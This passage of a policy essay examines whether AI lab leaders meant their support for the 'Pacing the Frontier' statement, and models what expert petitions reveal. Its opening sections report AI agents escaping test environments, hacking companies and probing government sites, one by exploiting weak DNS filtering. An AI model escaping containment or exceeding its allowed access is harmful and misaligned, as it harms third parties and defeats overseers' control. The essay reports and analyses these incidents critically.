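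OpenAI's training pauses delayed its work, which makes them look like stronger evidence, but they followed security failures. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the week the statement came out, Axios reported Altman as saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped.

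The September pause also began with an escape. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, summarises the document OpenAI published about it. On 20 September an agent with an information-retrieval task exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot outside its training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, permanently ended the affected training run, and said it might pause again as models became more capable. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running as normal. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to different misconduct, agents probing government websites.

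OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The company seems to have met its condition, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had.

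During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is slightly better evidence of caution than the pause, since a company can ignore a disappointing safety assessment more easily than a break-in. However, OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had good political reasons to look careful.

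OpenAI would probably have paused without "Pacing the Frontier". It had already pledged in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach might have crossed that threshold. The statement may have influenced how OpenAI described its decision, since the September document was titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Even some politicians who supported the statement emphasised the breaches. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's press release, cites them as the reason AI needs mandatory rules.

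Some invented figures show why the cause of a pause matters. Suppose a lab whose leaders meant what they signed would pause after a serious breach 90% of the time, and a lab whose leaders didn't would pause 60% of the time to limit the legal and political damage. A pause after a breach is then 1.5 times as likely if the leaders were sincere. Suppose also that sincere leaders would delay a model without any incident 20% of the time, and insincere leaders 4% of the time. Such a delay is 5 times as likely if the leaders were sincere, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity than a pause after a breach.

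Over the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes by its own models, 北京商报 reported. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and suspended non-essential training. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures were a response to incidents.

In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the US labs are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap.

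This goes beyond anything Amodei signed, and he had the authority to decide it, so it is among the best evidence that he meant his signature. But it rests on his own account, because outsiders can't see when training would otherwise have begun. He published that account eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors as well as regulators were paying attention.

### Have the labs tried to slow down together?

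When John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed "Pacing the Frontier", he added that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked labs to do so in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators didn't want the framework to replace laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

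Over the next ten days, several lab heads publicly supported coordination, though not necessarily because of the letter. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs first admit outside evaluators and then coordinate within democratic countries, after which governments would seek a global agreement. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay's general direction.

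Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei said in November that they had started work. Inspectors with access like an employee's could catch a lab that falsely claimed to be slowing down, so admitting them is riskier for an insincere company than for a sincere one. Amodei was more cautious about coordination, writing that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

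Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach. He didn't give the July statement as a reason, although he linked to it when he used the phrase "pacing the frontier". It is more likely that his signature and his essay had the same cause than that signing changed his behaviour.

The endorsements of 12 September weakened each lab's usual excuse for racing, that its rivals had no interest in slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is too strict, because fear of Chinese competitors or legal trouble might keep even a sincere lab head from slowing down. Amodei thought US labs could safely slow down only by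 as much as their lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

The companies' joint action was to sign more texts. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacked teeth. Both texts fit what the companies had endorsed in July. But a head of state was behind each, and refusing a president's invitation has its own drawbacks, so the signatures add little evidence of what the companies would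 choose for themselves.

By the end of November, Amodei was still trying to get a common limit into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed requiring labs to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would meanwhile adopt a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this offer close to worthless. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, a 14-day wait for each generation delays the disaster by only 84 days. Häggström also thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

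The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. One would expect that gap from someone who thinks restraint is worth much more when it is collective, but also from a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little. The six-week delay is harder to explain as an attempt to get credit, because it was three times as long and Anthropic had not promised anyone it would wait.

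Other critics object to Anthropic's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed, joined a new statement against his company. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Neither text Amodei signed forbids building such systems, so he hasn't broken a promise here. The charge is that his conduct doesn't match his warnings, and it succeeds only if Anthropic would do more good by slowing down on its own than he thinks.

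### What have the labs asked lawmakers for?

Anthropic's draft federal AI bill is more revealing than an essay because the company circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

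Safety advocates called Anthropic's proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed strongly with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft may never have expressed what Anthropic wanted, or the criticism may have changed the company's position. Either way, Anthropic's lobbyists would now embarrass Amodei if they contradicted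 what he has said publicly.

The draft fits poorly with the idea behind his July signature, though it didn't contradict the statement he signed, which concerned an international effort to develop tools. Pacing means slowing down before anyone can prove that disaster is close, and a government could hardly do that if it first had to prove imminent catastrophe in court. A sharper test is whether Anthropic supports stricter bills. One candidate is the revised FRONTIER Act, which, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would leave states free to go further and treats self-improving AI as a separate catastrophic risk.

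Alex Bores, one of the legislators who had asked for the pacing framework, accused OpenAI in September of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Senate had passed an audit requirement four days before the July statement came out. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that by early December the requirement was still stuck in negotiations with the House, whose version has no such provision.

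If Bores is right, this lobbying is the clearest conflict between a company's conduct and its endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier". Independent audits are one of the tools any verified slowdown would need. OpenAI could reply that it wants national or international audits instead of separate state rules, so the lobbying doesn't strictly contradict the text. The lobbying is evidence about OpenAI as a company, and nothing Bores said connects it to Pachocki or the other employees who signed.

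Political donations can also show what people in the industry want, because donors pay to help or defeat particular candidates. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the main backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund that launched with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, and its first target was Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, which gives him a personal reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

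Both donors gave before the July statement, so neither was responding to it or breaking it. Anthropic's gift is consistent with Amodei's signature. Brockman gave his own money, but it went to a fund that campaigns against a candidate who wrote a safety law, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's leadership as a whole wants binding restraint. OpenAI's preference for national rules would be more convincing if Brockman spent as much to elect people who would pass them.

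## When does a more specific statement tell the audience more?

OpenAI can lobby against state audit rules without breaking its word, because "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't mention audits. If the organisers had asked for mandatory outside audits in every state, critics would have had a much clearer test of the signers' conduct. But some signers would have dropped out, and OpenAI would probably have withheld its endorsement. Whether the audience would have learned more depends on which signers would have dropped out.

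### What does an expert weigh before signing?

In a simple model, an expert signs a statement if

*e* × *v* + *s* > *c*

where *e* is how much the expert expects the signature to raise the chance of the policy, *v* is how much the expert values that policy, *s* is the benefit of signing for its own sake, such as colleagues' approval, and *c* is the cost.

On a long list, *e* is tiny. In Ginzburg's petition model, a citizen multiplies the chance that the legislature will approve the petition by the chance that their signature takes it over the threshold, and signs if the product is worth the cost. If signing always cost a cent, nobody in a large enough country would sign, because the chance of being decisive would shrink towards zero. Ginzburg avoids this unrealistic result by letting the cost shrink as the population grows.

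Ekmekci and Lauermann assume instead that citizens care about each other. Suppose a policy would be worth $20 to each of a million people, and one signature has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about. That chance is worth two-thousandths of a cent to someone who counts only their own gain, but $20 to someone who counts everyone's gain equally. An expert who fears that AI could kill everyone has many other people to consider, so alarm raises *v*.

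A specific demand divides people who share a fear of AI. An alarmed expert who thinks government licences would only protect the largest labs opposes licensing, and won't sign a call for it even if signing has no personal downside.

A specific demand usually costs more to sign, too, which can make signatures more informative. A company can comfortably endorse a text that asks nothing of it, but an employee who demands a halt to training is contradicting the employer's plans. Suppose experts' costs of signing range evenly from 0 to 100, and that experts sign if their cost is below 50 when they are alarmed and below 40 when they aren't. Then 50% sign if they are alarmed and 40% if they aren't. If a bolder text adds 38 to everyone's cost, these rates fall to 12% and 2%, and the likelihood ratio of a signature rises from 1.25 to 6. With either text, 10 in every 100 experts sign only if they are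 alarmed, but the bolder one loses nearly all the people who would have signed either way. If it added 50, nobody would sign.

A more specific statement could raise or lower *e*. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress, argues that protests with focused, clear messages are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. But a message can be clear without containing a detailed demand. The extinction statement, for example, was highly focused and proposed no policy.

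A drastic demand also needs stronger evidence behind it. Suppose a government is 20% sure that experts are privately alarmed. It would fund research into licensing if it were 30% sure, but would introduce licences only if it were 80% sure. A list of signatures would have to multiply the government's odds by 1.7 to justify the research and by 16 to justify the licences. Ekmekci and Lauermann call this requirement the burden of proof. They find that a petition can convey information only if the burden isn't too heavy, since experts have little reason to sign a list that the government will probably ignore.

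Participants who are too eager can also damage their credibility. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, higher stakes have the same effect as lower costs, so experts with reassuring evidence may join in too, like the 101 experts who all signed.

### How much can the audience learn from the whole list?

Three invented texts show how these effects combine. The first expresses concern about AI and asks governments to take the risk seriously, the second demands that they license the largest training runs, and the third demands that they nationalise the frontier labs. In this example, the audience wants to know whether the experts in a field are privately alarmed. An expert signs only if they accept the demand and think signing is worth the cost. All the figures are illustrations, and each cell gives the share if experts are alarmed, then the share if they aren't.

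| Text | Accept the demand | Of those, think signing is worth the cost | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 62.5% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 40% |
| Licensing | 25% / 10% | 40% / 20% | 10% / 2% |
| Nationalisation | 7.5% / 10% | 40% / 20% | 3% / 2% |

The licensing and nationalisation texts are equally specific and equally costly to sign. They differ only in how many alarmed experts accept the remedy. Alarm makes experts more likely to support licensing but slightly less likely to support nationalisation, perhaps because they fear a race between state-owned labs. Experts who would support nationalisation without being alarmed may just want the public to share the profits.

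A signature on the concern text has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The ratio is 5 for the licensing text and 1.5 for the nationalisation text. By these ratios alone, both specific texts appear more informative than the vague one.

But the audience can also learn from the people who don't sign. Evidence from everybody is easier to combine when measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, because the amounts add instead of multiplying. Evidence worth one nat multiplies the odds by the constant *e*, about 2.72, so evidence that multiplies them by 20 is worth ln 20, or about 3 nats.

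Let *p* be the signing rate if experts are alarmed and *q* the rate if they aren't. If they are in fact alarmed, the average evidence from one invited person's decision is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the evidence from a signature, weighted by how often people sign, and the second is the evidence from a refusal, weighted by how often they refuse. For the three texts, the arithmetic is:

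- Concern: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.1116 − 0.0912 = 0.0204
- Licensing: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.02) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.98) = 0.1609 − 0.0766 = 0.0843
- Nationalisation: 0.03 ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.0122 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.002

The table shows what these averages mean for an audience that knows how many experts the organisers invited. Its fifth column assumes that the organisers invite 100 experts and that exactly the expected number sign.

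| Text | Ratio of a signature | Ratio of a refusal | Nats per person invited | 100 invitations multiply the odds by | Invitations needed to multiply the odds by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.020 | 7.7 | about 150 |
| Licensing | 5 | 0.92 | 0.084 | about 4,600 | about 36 |
| Nationalisation | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 1.25 | about 1,350 |

The licensing text gets a fifth as many signatures as the concern text but is about four times as informative. The government needs its odds multiplied by 16 to justify licences, and 10 signatures on the licensing text out of 100 invitations would easily achieve that. Fifty signatures on the concern text would justify only the research.

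Each signature on the nationalisation text is stronger evidence than a signature on the concern text, but the list as a whole is much weaker evidence. Three signatures multiply the odds by 3.4, but the 97 refusals together cancel most of that gain, even though each one barely changes the odds.

Ignoring the refusals would mislead an audience about every text, especially popular ones. Alone, the 50 signatures on the concern text multiply the odds by about 70,000. Counting the 50 refusals as well reduces that factor to 7.7.

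If experts aren't alarmed, the evidence should point against alarm, by an average of 0.020 nats per person for the concern text, 0.051 for the licensing text and 0.002 for the nationalisation text. The three texts therefore stay in the same order. All these totals assume that experts decide independently, and they would be limited by any error common to the signers, such as an error about the organisers' reach.

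### What if nobody knows who received an invitation?

Audiences rarely know how many experts were invited to sign. Suppose the licensing text has 100 signatures. If the organisers invited 1,000 experts, 10% signed, which is what the audience should expect if experts are alarmed. If they invited 5,000, only 2% signed, which is what it should expect if experts aren't alarmed. The same 100 signatures can therefore be strong evidence for or against alarm, depending on the number of invitations. They switch from one to the other at roughly 2,000 invitations, a signing rate of about 5%.

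We don't know how many employees the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" reached. The 330 OpenAI signatories in akrolsmir's copy were about 3% of the company's staff, but they would be 33% of those reached if the organisers had contacted only 1,000 OpenAI employees. Politicians tend to cite only the total. Gottheimer, for example, described the statement as a letter "signed by more than 1,300 employees at frontier AI labs".

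The number of signatures on a specific statement is harder to interpret when few experts sign it. If half of all experts sign, an observer with a rough idea of the field's size can tell that signing was common. But a hundred names could be a tenth of a small field or a hundredth of a large one.

### What does refusing a specific demand reveal?

People who are sure of the danger may still refuse to sign a specific text because they doubt its remedy. Suppose 600 of 1,000 experts are alarmed about AI, and 200 of those 600 want a moratorium on training larger models. Another 50 experts who aren't alarmed also want one, perhaps to protect jobs. If only half of these 250 supporters sign a text demanding a moratorium, and nobody else does, it gets 125 signatures. A text that only describes the danger might attract 80% of the alarmed experts and 40% of the others, or 640 people.

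| Text | Signers | Share of signers who are alarmed | Share of non-signers who are alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a moratorium | 125 | 80% | 57% |
| Describes the danger | 640 | 75% | 33% |

Everyone who signs the moratorium text wants a moratorium, so a signature is excellent evidence of support for that policy. But the text is a poor way to tell which experts are alarmed, because 57% of those who don't sign it are alarmed, compared with 60% of experts in general. The danger text separates alarmed experts from the rest much better, although each signature on it is slightly weaker evidence of alarm. An audience that used the short list of moratorium signers to judge how many experts are alarmed would badly underestimate the number.

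Refusing to sign can also express a moderate view. *Voting as communicating* (2016) models citizens who use their votes to tell politicians how far to go. Those with extreme views vote for extreme parties that may have little chance of winning, while moderates abstain because a vote for either side would encourage it to go too far. The paper's abstract suggests the same reasoning applies to protests and letters to officials.

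This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the pause letter's signers, some of whom endorsed a much stronger demand than they wanted. The difference may depend on what signers expect a letter to achieve. On the earlier scale from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (a full pause), someone whose ideal is 4 gains if the letter moves policy from 0 to 2, but loses if it moves policy all the way to 10. That person should sign an ambitious letter if it seems bound to fall short, but refuse to sign the same letter if it seems likely to succeed. Moderates could therefore stop signing a demand just as governments begin to take it seriously.

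Other people don't sign because they think someone else knows better. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models an election in which everybody wants the same outcome but some have better information. Some citizens ignore what they know and abstain, deferring to the better informed. A specific statement probably encourages this kind of deference. A specialist in computer vision may feel qualified to say that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but not to choose the amount of computation above which a lab should need a licence.

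Sometimes a person or company that refuses to sign a statement clears up the ambiguity by explaining its position. In July 2026 Anthropic's name was missing from an open letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) called the company "notably absent". Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the US and about misuse in cyber or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A reader who saw only the list of signatories might well have assumed that Anthropic wanted a ban. Few people who don't sign a letter get this much attention or have any reason to publish an explanation.

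### Who still signs when signing is costly?

If a specific demand makes signing riskier, the people who still sign may have unusually secure jobs. Suppose half the experts who receive the licensing text have secure jobs. The rates below average to the same 10% and 2% as before.

| Experts | Sign if alarmed | Sign if not | Ratio of a signature | Nats per person invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 18% | 3.8% | 4.7 | 0.149 |
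| Insecure job | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.028 |

A signature from someone with an insecure job is about twice as strong evidence of alarm as one from someone with a secure job. But so few people with insecure jobs sign that the audience learns only about a fifth as much from the whole group as from signers with secure jobs. A randomly chosen signature is stronger evidence that the signer has a secure job than that experts are alarmed. If alarmed and unalarmed experts are equally likely before the list appears, the likelihood ratios are about 10 and 5, respectively.

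This doesn't matter much if secure and insecure experts hold the same views. If they differ, the list mainly reflects the opinions of tenured professors, retired researchers and wealthy founders. An audience that knows which signers are secure can partly correct for this, but it still won't know the opinions of people who were too nervous to sign.

Raising the rewards for signing may not make signatures more informative. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can do more to impress an audience. As the incentives to impress grow, people's actions reveal more about who can impress easily and less about what they would naturally do. Similarly, signatures on a prestigious statement could come disproportionately from people for whom signing is easy. Frankel and Kartik also find that adding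 observers can make actions less informative to those already watching. For example, an employee might sign sincerely if only a government would see the list, but sign or refuse for different reasons if managers and future employers could see it too.

Costs can also select people with extreme views. In *Meetings with costly participation*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000) model a meeting that anyone can attend at some cost, where the decision is a compromise among those present. In their model, few people attend, and those who do hold extreme positions. Someone who already likes the expected compromise gains little by attending, while someone far from it may gain enough to outweigh the cost. In a 2004 correction to one of their examples, published under the same title, they still found a range of moderate positions from which nobody attends.

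*Understanding Participatory Democracy*, a plain-language account of the same research, explains why attendance stays low. One more person can noticeably change the decision only if there is a wide gap between the positions of those already there, and wide gaps are likely only when few people come. It predicts that "a small number of extremists" will take part wherever participation is voluntary and costly.

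Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, studied public meetings that set the rules for clam fishing off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to attend than firms that preferred moderate ones. Firms that were larger, more influential or closer to the meetings also attended more often, so attendance can depend on both views and resources.

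Unlike people in a meeting, signers of a statement usually can't negotiate the text. They can only decide whether to support it, so an extremist may refuse to sign a moderate demand. But if a statement demands something drastic and signing it is risky, its signers may be people who would have supported it regardless of the latest evidence. The audience then learns that committed supporters exist, which it probably already knew.

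A specific statement can still tell the audience little, as economists' petitions show. *Economist Petitions* examined 35 US petitions from 1994 to 2009, which had 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. It classified 15 petitions as favouring less government intervention and 13 as favouring more. Almost all frequent signers leaned heavily to one side. They may have judged each petition on its merits and kept reaching conclusions that fitted their general outlook. Even so, anyone who knew a frequent signer's politics could have guessed most of that person's signatures, and would have learned little about the policy from one more. A signature on a petition from the other side would have told them much more.

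### When is a more specific demand worth the lost signatures?

When few people sign, a simple approximation gives the information per person invited:

*p* × (ln *r* − 1 + 1/*r*)

where *r* is the likelihood ratio of a signature. Halving the signing rate halves the information, so a narrower text has to make each signature correspondingly more informative.

The term in brackets is about 0.07 when the ratio is 1.5, 0.81 when it is 5 and 1.40 when it is 10. If a more specific demand raises the ratio from 1.5 to 5, the statement can lose about nine-tenths of its signers before the list becomes less informative. If it raises the ratio from 5 to 10, the statement can lose only about two-fifths of them. Organisers therefore gain more by making a very vague text somewhat more specific than by narrowing a text that already separates people well.

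Half of alarmed experts would sign the concern text. A specific text that alarmed experts sign five times as often as others remains at least as informative until its signing rate falls to about 2.5% among alarmed experts and 0.5% among others. If the ratio is only 1.5, about 23% of alarmed experts would need to sign. The comparison therefore depends most on how much more often alarmed experts accept the remedy than unalarmed ones do. A demand can lose many signatures and still be as informative if it follows naturally from the danger and people have few other reasons to support it, but not if it divides the alarmed experts or appeals to people for unrelated reasons.

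The audience must also know roughly who could have signed, or it can't tell whether a short list reflects a small field or widespread refusal. And it must care about the specific request. A government considering licences learns more from a call for licences, even if the list is short and many frightened experts refuse to sign. Someone who only wants to know how many experts are frightened would learn more from a statement that describes the danger precisely but proposes no remedy, like the extinction statement.

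## What happened when AI risk statements demanded more?

Nobody has tested how the same experts respond to a vague statement and a demanding one offered in the same week. The closest evidence is the record of people who responded to several of the four AI risk statements.

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
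| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer | Declined | Signed | Signed | Not eligible, but endorsed it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Declined | Signed | Didn't sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Declined | Signed | Didn't sign | Not among the reported signers; OpenAI endorsed it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Declined | Signed | Didn't sign | Not among the reported signers |

For Altman and Hassabis, the last column relies on two lists of the best-known signers, one in Nolan and one in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Neither list includes them. Bengio and Mowshowitz couldn't sign because they don't work for a frontier company.

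All five signed the extinction statement, which committed signatories to the least. The three lab heads declined to sign either of the two texts that would have restricted their companies.

### Why did people decline the pause letter?

Hassabis explained his refusal to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about him and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), quotes him as saying that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". Hassabis asked who would have stopped apart from the signatories, and who would have monitored them. He thought a pause would have to cover the whole world, including China.

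He also thought a pause could do harm. During a ten-year moratorium, companies would keep improving chips and building data centres, so by the end a gifted programmer in a garage might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. "Random actors" would then have replaced the few leading developers, who know each other.

That second argument is weak against the actual letter. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years but by only 19% in six months. His points about coverage and monitoring apply to a pause of any length.

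Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. Like Hassabis, he thought a six-month pause would achieve little, though the two disagreed about much else. Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban frontier development outright and to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, so his missing signature was not a sign of complacency.

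Mowshowitz also declined to sign, because he thought the letter deeply flawed, but at first he was glad it existed. By October 2025 he regretted that. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that critics had used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He also thought the letter had weakened the impact of the extinction statement. Critics might well have found something else to mock, but if he is right, a specific demand can harm the credibility of people who never signed it.

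Hassabis hesitated even over the extinction statement, telling Mallaby that he would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Mallaby, Meta and supporters of open-weight models were the notable non-signers. Hassabis said the point was that the risk of catastrophe was "nonzero", which is a weaker claim than many readers probably inferred from his signature.

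These explanations appeared in March 2026, almost three years after the events, so hindsight may have made them neater. But the objections about coverage and monitoring are specific, and "Pacing the Frontier" later asked for tools that might address them.

### Did the superintelligence statement reveal two camps?

Max Tegmark thought the extinction statement had concealed an important disagreement. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he divides people who worry about AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable because of competition, weak regulation or China, so its own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Tegmark wrote that the 2025 text "conveniently separates the two groups".

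He thinks the division matters for policy because Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines. Most decision-makers he meets don't know about the division and ask only whether he is for or against AI. In signaling terms, he claims that the two camps sent the same signal in 2023 and different signals in 2025.

The claim fits the heads of the US labs well but their employees much less well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six signatories among current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta or xAI. It is hard to believe that everyone else at these companies belonged to Camp A and almost nobody there opposed racing, because nine months later more than a thousand of their employees asked for tools to slow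 AI down.

The institute also found that one lab head, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI, had signed. A company that isn't leading the race would lose less from a ban, so Zhang's signature may reflect z.AI's competitive position as much as any fear of superintelligence.

Some people declined because of a single clause. A commenter on Tegmark's post, who had signed the extinction statement, would "happily" have signed the new one if it had required only scientific consensus. The commenter objected to also requiring "strong public buy-in", pointing out that the public had once opposed the smallpox vaccine and seat belts. Nate Soares had a similar objection to giving the public a veto, but he signed, so Tegmark's test would put the two in opposite camps.

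Signing meant accepting a prohibition and each of its two conditions, and being willing to say so publicly. Suppose that 80% of Camp B, the people who oppose racing, would meet each of these four requirements, independently of the others. Only about 41% (0.8⁴) would meet all four and sign. An observer who relied on the list would wrongly assign the other 59% to Camp A.

Another commenter held parts of both positions, saying that the world should try hard to coordinate, but that people should also prepare for a race and a fairly responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes these views as two compatible plans, where Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on Plan 2 because Plan 1 looks unlikely to succeed, and still want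 Plan 1 to work.

That reply came from someone who is pessimistic about alignment and thinks people should usually sign anyway. They worry that asking "which side are you on?" will push sincere supporters of Plan 2 towards colleagues who mainly want to win the race. A commenter answered that the plans conflict in practice, because someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to speed up to help the most careful developer win.

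Others objected to the tone of Tegmark's question, fearing that AI safety would become a matter of group identity, as climate change has in the United States. A defender of the post replied that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it have very different goals, and that a shared label hides this.

People disagree about whether to prohibit superintelligence, and the extinction statement couldn't show who held which view. The 2025 list identifies people who accepted one particular text, but it is much weaker evidence about everyone else, especially since at least one lab employee told Tegmark he hadn't signed because he feared for his career.

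The lab heads may not fit neatly in Camp A. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time, and argues that the statement asked for little more. A commenter replied that the statement should say more explicitly that any commitment applies only if the whole world coordinates. Without that wording, a lab head who signed and kept building would look like a hypocrite. A prohibition would presumably bind every lab anyway, so the missing wording can't fully explain why none of the three signed, but including it would have made signing easier.

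### Did the 2025 text demand too much or specify too little?

The policy writer Dean Ball thought the superintelligence statement was counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduced much of the debate, Ball argued that any version a government could carry out "would not feel nice to sign". Ball said somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination, but that this would require giving some global organisation almost unchecked power to stop them, which he thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

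The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a goal before they have a method, then work out specific plans once everyone knows how many others share the goal. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, saying campaigners were right to want a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

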